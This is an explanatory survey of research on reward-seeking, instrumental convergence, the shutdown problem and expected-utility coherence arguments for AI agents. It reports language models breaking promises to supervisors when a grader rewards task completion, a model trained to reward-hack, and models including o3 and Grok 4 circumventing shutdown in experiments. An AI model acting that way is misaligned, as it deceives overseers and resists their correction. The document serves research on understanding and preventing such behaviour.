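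A language model could also learn to aim at the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what that grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to make the two aims conflict to tell the models apart.

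The researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of synthetic documents such as news articles, memos and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a described behavior. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used the style its grader rewards than the second copy did. If both copies follow the grader, this difference is large and positive.

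The opposing party is essential because, when the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time, the models inferred that the others would want the same thing. A model that believed the grader liked a style might then use that style to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They averaged the results over three features of coding style and 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints favored the grader over users, and over OpenAI's leadership, more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents compared two parties other than the grader, the preference between them changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have increased sensitivity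 to graders in particular.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. The documents indicated either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
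|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have wrongly concluded that it was generally more honest.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to *reward-hack*, or get high scores by cheating on tests. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling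 Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a weaker reward-hacker based on Kimi K2.5 shifted much less.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favors one party. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. One failed replication on a different model counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't undermine the o3 result.

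Training on more varied tasks may favor reward-seeking reasoning. Suppose an AI is trained for 10,000 runs. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced in every run. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced in at most 100 runs, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, in which enough diversity in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed.

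*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common over a run. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for comparing and testing arguments about what training favors, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

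This does not make reward the utility function of a trained model. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count as reward-seekers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In the terms used for the courier, approval is a final goal for the first kind of model and an instrumental goal for the second. Both kinds could break the same promises in the same tests but behave differently once no grader could affect them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a variety of related motivations plausible. The tests also compare choices under two sets of beliefs without varying the odds of different outcomes, so they can show that a model cares what the grader rewards, but not that it weighs its chances of reward by their expected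 value.

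## Predicting agents with unknown goals in AI safety

Safety researchers often try to predict how an AI agent will behave without knowing its goals. A common method is to assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and work out which choices would be best under most of the utility functions it could have.

Steve Omohundro gave an informal version of this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Whether an agent wants to deliver parcels or count grains of sand, it can't do so once someone has switched it off, so agents with very different final goals share a reason to keep running. Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources as means that serve most goals. Researchers call this thesis *instrumental convergence*. Together with the orthogonality thesis, it suggests that a capable system with strange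 goals might still resist shutdown and compete with people for resources.

Gallow objects to the argument because an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people set out to make a billion, because trying takes years and usually fails. Sia, Gallow's hypothetical superintelligence, might want only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources or improve her own mind would delay that.

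An agent may also have several final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival can serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for people's wishes. Predicting the agent's behavior therefore requires assumptions about which goals it has and how it weighs them.

### Counting reward functions

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the argument into theorems about Markov decision processes. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they proved that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries.

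A small example shows how symmetry produces the result. Suppose a van can switch itself off permanently or drive to any of three depots and stay there. Each of the four end states gives a fixed reward at every step, so the optimal policy is to go to the state with the highest reward. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the depots makes that depot optimal instead. Since there are three depots, for every reward function that makes shutdown optimal, three others make staying on optimal.

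Here "optimal" means maximizing expected utility, so the argument assumes that the agent always goes to the end state with the highest expected return. Each swap changes which end state that is. A satisficer that found all four rewards good enough could switch itself off however they were arranged.

The theorems count reward functions but don't estimate how likely anyone is to build an agent with a particular one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what would happen after most such swaps tells us little about how the agent will actually behave. It also objects that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, not pursuing goals to a catastrophic end. *The Veto Variable* notes Turner's separate argument that trained policies don't optimize reward.

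In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to model trained systems more closely. As Thorstad describes their model, training teaches the agent a reward function that leads to optimal behavior in the states it has visited, and every such function is equally likely. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never visited. Training has placed no limits on the rewards there, so the same swaps apply, and if the agent can move on to enough states, it very probably avoids shutdown.

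Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Pointing out that they could also use the snake to scare children hardly lowers the chance that they walk away. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. This is a good reason to doubt the model's probabilities, but it is less reassuring about a system trained on few shutdown requests, a concern Thorstad accepts.

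### Desires drawn at random

Gallow works with arbitrary desires instead of rewards. Sia's desires assign a number to every possible world, and Gallow treats each number as a random draw. The draws are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

Proposition 3 in Gallow's paper states that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow's proof is more technical, but the main idea is that every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each number moves to the same distance on the other side of the expected value. Expected utility is a weighted sum of these numbers, so in the mirror image the difference in expected utility between the two acts changes sign, and Sia's preference reverses.

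This step fails for other decision rules. Suppose one act leads to a certain world and the other could lead to any of three others, with the utilities of all four worlds drawn from the same distribution. A Sia who followed maximin would choose the certain world unless it was the worst of the four, so she would choose it three times in four. A Sia who maximized expected utility would be equally likely to choose either act.

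With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Proposition 4 covers grand-world decisions, in which each world can result from only one of the acts, and assumes that the draws follow the same normal distribution. According to the proposition, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible worlds. An act that leads to one world for certain scores 1, a coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71, and an even lottery over four worlds scores 0.5.

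The expected utility of an uncertain act tends to be moderate, because good and bad draws cancel out when averaged over many worlds. An act with a certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad. If Sia can choose among the three acts just described, their probabilities of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 percent, matching Gallow's illustration. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

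In a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5), which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. The act must beat n − 1 rivals to be chosen, and it has an even chance against each (Proposition 3). Beating one rival is evidence that the act's expected utility is high, which can only raise its chance of beating the next, so multiplying the even chances gives a minimum. An act that spreads its probability over a vast number of worlds comes close to this minimum, because its expected utility is almost always near the average and Sia chooses it only if every rival's is below that.

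Sequential choices produce two more biases. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for five days, and Sia can take that day's prize or wait. If all five desires come from the same distribution, the first prize has a one in five chance of being the best, so Sia has an 80 percent chance of waiting on the first day. More generally, she tends to favor choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds this bias in both sophisticated and resolute agents, though for different reasons and perhaps to different degrees.

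Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will certainly choose prize *a* if she changes them, but can choose either *a* or *b* if she keeps them. She may also care about whether her desires change, so there are three possible results: *a* with new desires, *a* with old ones, and *b* with old ones. Changing is best only if she values *a* with new desires most. If the values she assigns to the three results are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability two-thirds.

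Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. If anything, a smarter Sia might be harder for the present Sia to predict, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. The preference for more choices can also conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play.

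### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney asks whether power is a convergent instrumental goal and defines it by the lotteries an agent can bring about. The agent's utilities are again random, but the assumptions are weaker than Gallow's. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, every region of possible utility functions must have some probability, and the agent must almost surely care about something. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney compares positions in a decision tree in four ways:

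| One position gives more power if its lotteries | A random agent choosing between the two positions |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's and some more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| contain all of the other's in their interior | chooses it with probability 1 |
| include all of the other's and some more, after relabeling outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
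| contain all of the other's in their interior, after relabeling outcomes | is more likely than not to choose it |

The first row is Tarsney's Proposition 1. Suppose the courier can wait or choose Go-Return, and a map would add Go-Shortcut. With the map, the courier can still do everything it could before, so no expected utility maximizer is worse off with the map. Tarsney uses the separating hyperplane theorem to show that some are strictly better off.

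The lotteries available without the map form a line segment in the triangle of all lotteries over A, B and C. With more strategies they could form a wider region, but it would have no dents or holes because strategies can be mixed. By the theorem, one can draw a straight line separating any lottery outside such a region from the whole region. Lotteries with equal expected utility also lie along straight lines. One can therefore choose utilities so that these lines run parallel to the dividing line and expected utility rises toward the outside lottery, which then has higher expected utility than every lottery in the region.

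For the courier, the utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 used earlier do this, since they make Go-Shortcut the best strategy. Go-Shortcut remains best after small changes to these utilities, so there is a region of utility functions on which having the map is better, and that region has nonzero probability. Agents who gain nothing from the map choose at random. A randomly drawn agent therefore takes the map more than half the time.

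This argument also depends on the rule. An agent that violates independence may pay to remove one of its own options, as Frieda did when she bound herself to a gamble. Having more lotteries available is never worse for an expected utility maximizer that trusts its later choices, but it can be worse for Frieda.

Proposition 2, in the second row, concerns a position that expands the available lotteries in every direction. An agent can take the best lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and stay within the larger set. Every agent that cares about anything therefore strictly prefers the larger set and will accept some risk of its worst outcome to get it.

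Tarsney uses these results to support parts of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually produce the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Resources such as money and computing power may help with almost any end, though Tarsney admits that this view of them is a considerable idealization. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, in which case neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's.

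Relabeling outcomes allows more comparisons, but the results are weaker. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the two lower ones, so going down gives more power in the sense of the third row. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and the two preferences are equally likely.

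Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. With three outcomes, the proof compares these positions:

- **Eliminate**: the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- **Boost**: the agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and each of the others has probability 1/5.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, gets an expected utility of 1 from Eliminate and 0.8 from Boost. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two, gets 0.5 from Eliminate and 0.6 from Boost. Nearly all random agents therefore choose Eliminate if nearly all are easy to please, and Boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow both cases. A complete ranking must place one position above the other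 or rank them equal, so it would be wrong in at least one case.

The problem shrinks as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever the agent wants, no option has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and nearly absolute power comes close. If the courier could bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, its expected utility would be at least 0.99, compared with 0.889 for its ordinary evening. It would accept up to about a 10 percent chance of its worst outcome to get that power. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

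One agent can gain power in this sense without others losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Why Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions

Gallow judges the instrumental convergence thesis mostly false, while Tarsney partly vindicates it. Their theorems are compatible because Gallow's even odds apply to two acts that each produce a single lottery, while Tarsney's results about inclusion apply to positions from which an agent can still choose among several lotteries.

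A more important difference is how finely they describe outcomes. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that an agent that keeps running but does nothing could produce the same outcomes as one that has been destroyed. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, these are different outcomes, and Sia might want to be switched off for its own sake. No option's lotteries can then include another's, so Tarsney's first two propositions never apply.

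Gallow's preference for more choices still holds after this change. Suppose shutdown leads to one world and staying on lets Sia choose among four others. If the utilities of all five worlds are drawn from the same distribution, staying on has a four-in-five chance of being best. Inclusion gives a stronger result, because it guarantees that staying on is at least as good for every agent. Tarsney responds to a similar worry, about preferences over one's own acts, by arguing that an agent we know nothing about seems no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Such preferences might therefore leave the overall tendency to seek power in place.

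Tarsney and Gallow also make different assumptions about desires. Suppose every agent hates one of three outcomes, chosen at random, and values the other two equally. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions of desires arbitrarily close to this one. If offered C for certain or a coin toss between A and B, two-thirds of these agents would choose C, because the outcome they hate is A or B. Gallow rules out such distributions by requiring each desire to be as likely to fall above its expected value as below it.

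Neither paper shows that real systems will have anything like random goals. People train AI systems for particular purposes, and Tarsney accepts that such systems might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power.

### What past behavior reveals

Gallow and Tarsney take the agent's probabilities as given and leave its utilities open, whereas Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do the reverse. Their observer sees the agent's decisions and the resulting utilities in one setting, but doesn't know the agent's *world model* (its beliefs about what causes what). They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed setting.

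In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40 percent of the original patients. The AI must now treat new patients whose other medication keeps their blood pressure at that level. On one world model, X helps 80 percent of the new patients and Y helps 20 percent. On another, X helps 40 percent and Y helps 80 percent. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

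Of the original patients, 40 percent already had that blood pressure. X helped all of them, and Y helped half, or 20 percent of the population. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond if their blood pressure were changed to that level. The AI could therefore expect X to help anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and Y anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

If the new condition had been common before, the observer could make a firm prediction. Suppose 90 percent of the original patients had that blood pressure. Suppose also that 80 percent of all the original patients both had it and would be helped by X, while 20 percent both had it and would be helped by Y. X would then help at least 80 percent of the new patients and Y at most 30 percent, so an expected utility maximizer would choose X. Bellot and colleagues prove general conditions of this kind for ruling out a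 decision, and show that observing the agent in more settings narrows the bounds. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

The bounds widen if the AI maximizes expected utility only approximately, or if it aims at something other than the utility the observer measures. For example, the AI may have its own measure of recovery. Past behavior still provides some information if the observer knows that at least 90 percent of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the AI's, but none if the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related. Assuming that an agent maximizes expected utility therefore isn't enough for prediction without some knowledge of both its goals and its beliefs.

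### The shutdown problem

Some researchers respond to these results by designing agents that deliberately violate the axioms. Their main test case is the *shutdown problem*, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. In Elliott Thornley's version, as Thorstad reports it, the task is to design an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
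- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An expected utility maximizer's preferences between possible futures can give it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose the courier assigns a utility of 0.889 to continuing its evening and 0.70 to being shut down. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses it, so the courier's expected utility is 0.7945. Blocking the button would reduce the chance of shutdown to 10 percent and raise the expected utility to 0.870. Pressing it would raise the chance to 90 percent and lower the expected utility to 0.719. The courier therefore blocks the button. If it preferred being shut down, it would press the button instead.

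Thornley proved a general version of this result without assuming all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available, and it must prefer higher chances of better results. It must also treat equally good results as interchangeable within a lottery, plan by backward induction, and not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the future in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

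Making the agent indifferent between the two futures is not a robust solution, because one more parcel to deliver would be enough to give it a preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also report Thornley's second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one future or the other. Unlike indifference, a gap in preference survives small improvements, as it did for the courier torn between speed and security.

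### Training agents to have gaps in their preferences

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose giving agents such a gap through a condition called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Suppose someone might shut the courier down early or late in the evening. Under POST, the courier prefers more deliveries to fewer when it compares evenings of the same length, but it has no preference between a shorter evening and a longer one.

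This is a gap in preference rather than indifference, because the courier still doesn't prefer the late evening to the early one when the late one includes an extra delivery. POST therefore requires the agent to violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent its preferences. Money pumps don't rule this out, since such an agent can avoid sure losses by remembering and following a plan.

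Researchers train such agents with a reward called DReST, which penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The reward encourages the agent to vary its run length at random and to perform well at whatever length results. Researchers then score the agent on *neutrality*, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and *usefulness*, which is its performance at each length relative to the best possible at that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

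Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way with two reinforcement learning algorithms. On test problems, the agents scored 11 and 18 percent higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward. The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, which their online summary identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. The summary gives these results:

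| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where that was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 23% | 0% |

This is encouraging evidence that the training generalizes, but the models still gave something up to influence shutdown in a substantial share of cases. The tests involved small models and simple choices, so they do not show whether the method would work on an agent that makes long plans.

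Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. An agent that picks the length at random and collects every available coin has maximum usefulness by Cullen and colleagues' measure, but it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run offered a hundred coins, the agent would still pick the short one half the time. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer for not having paid. The dodger ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

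### Deferring under uncertainty

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows how agents would respond to a request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting, but drop it when told to. A request can change what an agent believes by giving it evidence that carrying on would be harmful. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, the request can also change what it prefers. Such an agent distinguishes between ignoring and obeying a request, so it violates the assumption that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

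Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models have a preference for survival. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved math problems and learned partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions about an unfinished task rather than a settled preference for survival.

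Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the *off-switch game* to develop the idea that a request carries information. In the game, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. Suppose it gives a proposed action a 60 percent chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the human decide, and the human always decides correctly, the action happens only when it is good. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6, so this robot maximizes expected utility by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

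The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 − *e*, so the robot defers only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot certain that the action was good would value acting at 1 and deferring at 1 − *e*, so it would never defer to a human who sometimes made mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that learn from human preferences, and conclude that safe systems must represent their uncertainty about what people want.

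Private information causes a different problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown when it and the human see different things, even if both want the same results and the human is fully rational. Some obvious remedies can make the AI more likely to avoid shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues also want AI systems to allow for gaps in *human* preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes human preferences are complete will treat this inconsistency as error, and if it is also certain of its own estimates, it will stop deferring to people. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say that they can't compare two options. Unlike Thornley's proposal, this doesn't require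 the agent to have no preference about when it shuts down.

One proposal for the shutdown problem is to give up continuity. An agent could receive a bonus, on top of the value of its tasks, for following a person's instructions about shutdown. The bonus must depend on the instruction, because an agent that always got it for being off would shut itself down unasked. It must also outweigh anything the agent could achieve by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 1, a bonus of 5 isn't enough once disobeying lets the agent finish six more tasks. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer good work to bad, because infinity plus 1 is the same as infinity plus 2.

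Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility with two parts. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. Such utilities are *non-Archimedean*, which means no number of completed tasks can add up to the value of complying.

In the model, each act either complies or doesn't, so many acts tie on compliance and the agent can still do useful work. If compliance were a matter of probability, the agent would have the same problem as the courier that put avoiding a fatal accident above everything else, and might spend all its time checking that its off switch worked. Benavoli and colleagues see this problem with a rule like "do not kill", which could forbid driving because any trip might cause a death. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare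 for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off.

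## Whether training and competition produce expected utility maximizers

Money pumps might help predict what AI systems will be like, even if they don't show that every rational agent must maximize expected utility. Developers want systems that don't waste resources. If only expected utility maximizers reliably avoid certain kinds of waste, training and competition should push capable systems toward maximizing expected utility. This prediction doesn't depend on other agents being irrational, since a courier that follows Buchak's rule may make defensible choices and still be replaced by one that delivers more parcels.

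Omohundro illustrated the argument with someone whose preferences form a cycle. They prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If each taxi ride costs $50, they can spend $150 and end up where they started. Bales reports that early versions of the argument assumed that AI systems would correct themselves. Software is easier to rewrite than a brain, so an AI that lost money this way would have a reason to change its preferences and the means to do it.

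The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales dates to 2015. In this version, the AI, its programmers or the training process can make the correction. This requires no knowledge of decision theory, because the lost $150 is reason enough to change something.

Yudkowsky limited the claim to waste that the optimizing process can remove "at a reasonable computational cost", other things being equal. For example, an agent might give a theorem a probability of 40 percent, then give 60 percent to the theorem and a lemma both being true, because thinking about the lemma suggested a proof. The second probability should never exceed the first, but avoiding every such error would take unlimited computation. Yudkowsky therefore predicts only that people won't be able to foresee any large inconsistency in a sufficiently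 optimized agent, because the agent could probably find and remove any that a person could foresee.

Yudkowsky also allowed that some inconsistencies might be harmless, that a training process might overlook others, and that a better theory than expected utility might exist. He added that someone might get a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous computers, without much optimization of the system itself. He concluded that the assumption of coherence "should not be a load bearing premise" of a plan for safe AI unless the plan has other safeguards.

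### Waste without an exploiter

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, also by Yudkowsky, describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant would save one life for $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. An administrator who pays for the transplant but not the machine could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less by doing the reverse. Except when a purchase is too large for the remaining budget, an administrator who avoids all such waste acts as if a life had one consistent price, even if they would refuse to set one.

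The pressure toward consistency doesn't depend on an adversary, since nobody is trying to exploit the hospital. But a consistent price for lives doesn't determine how to treat risk, so it is only part of expected utility maximization. Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs. He again hedges his conclusion, calling expected utility the obvious candidate for how an advanced AI might look to us "at least approximately, if we couldn't see it visibly running around in circles".

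How selection treats risk depends on what it rewards. If a training process scores the courier by its average utility over thousands of evenings, with outcomes worth 1, 0.9 and 0, it favors Go-Return over Wait. Suppose instead that delivery firms compete, and a firm closes the first time it loses a parcel. Go-Return loses a parcel 3 percent of the time, so only about 5 percent of the firms that use it survive 100 evenings, while every firm that waits survives. The survivors don't maximize expected utility on the original scale. An observer could describe them as maximizing the chance of staying in business, or as following maximin.

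Levine states the selection argument cautiously, saying that competition may favor agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them to do so. The firms fit this description, but their objective came from the rules of the competition.

The triviality objection applies here too, since some utility function makes riding in circles the best plan. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, suggested treating two histories as different outcomes only if some optimizing process in our world is likely to care about the difference. Developers care about $150 but not about the exact sequence of twitches a broken robot makes, so no utility function on outcomes defined this way can favor one sequence over another. This restriction gives the prediction some content, but only for someone who knows what those processes care about.

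### Bales's objections to the AVOIDANCE premise

Bales reconstructs the predictive argument with two main premises. The first, EXPLOITABILITY, is that any agent violating one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can be led into a sure loss. The second, AVOIDANCE, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't be exploitable in this way. Together they imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms and so behave as if it maximizes expected utility.

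EXPLOITABILITY fails for continuity, and Thornley disputes it for completeness. Bales doubts that a capable system would avoid the near-pump for continuity. For example, an AGI designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price for any reduction in its probability, however small.

The case for AVOIDANCE is that people will work hard to make AGI competent, that developers and markets will keep the most capable systems and drop the rest, and that AI will help improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce exploitability. Bales accepts that the argument has some force, but doubts that the pressures will remove exploitability entirely.

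Strong competition can leave exploitable, cyclic preferences in place. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as the courier's three operators, yet companies run this way survive in highly competitive markets. Democracies can also end up with cyclic preferences as governments change. Either these cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards are an imperfect comparison for AI, because a board has to reconcile several people's wishes and a single AI system may not have to.

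An agent with exploitable preferences also loses nothing if nobody exploits them. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the goods to trade. If an AGI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Bales notes that other AI systems might make exploitation more common, for instance by reading an AGI's source code.

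Satisfying the axioms also does little to protect an agent from a determined adversary. An expected utility maximizer is still vulnerable to fraudsters who lie, employers who use economic power, states that threaten force, and investors who know more than it does. A developer worried that a system will lose money in the stock market might do better to teach it finance than to remove the last cycle from its preferences.

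These points are stronger against arguments that appeal to adversaries than against arguments that appeal to ordinary waste. A passenger with cyclic preferences can waste money on taxis without the taxi company knowing about those preferences, and the hospital wastes money with no adversary. Bales acknowledges that an agent can lose out without an exploiter, but replies that this is a reason to expect immunity only to losses that are likely to arise naturally.

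### The costs of becoming coherent

Calculating expected utilities exactly can require an infeasible amount of computation. If the courier's decision depends on 50 yes-or-no facts about roads, weather and customers, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations. This is a problem even for an as-if maximizer, which doesn't have to calculate anything, because a system that *always* makes the choice with the highest expected utility has in effect solved the same problem, however it works inside. If no feasible process can solve it, no feasible system can behave that way in every case.

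This objection rules out perfect maximization in rich environments, but not good approximations. A courier that groups the 50 facts into "road probably open" and "road probably blocked" can do the calculation in an instant, but it may overlook a detail that matters. Yudkowsky's claim is largely compatible with this, since it concerns only inconsistencies that are easy to find.

Bales's third cost arises when an AI designs its own successor. The courier prefers the Moderate route to the Cautious one, Bold to Moderate, and Cautious to Bold. Suppose it builds a successor that lacks this cycle and ranks Bold first, Moderate second and Cautious last. The successor will pay to switch from Cautious to Bold, which is a change for the worse by the original courier's standards.

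The example shows that an inconsistent designer may have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Whether the designer would prefer a copy of itself is less clear, since the copy might pay to go around the whole cycle. The example also doesn't apply to human designers whose preferences about routes are consistent. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, describes the opposite incentive. Someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys one for $15. Together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to correct the AI.

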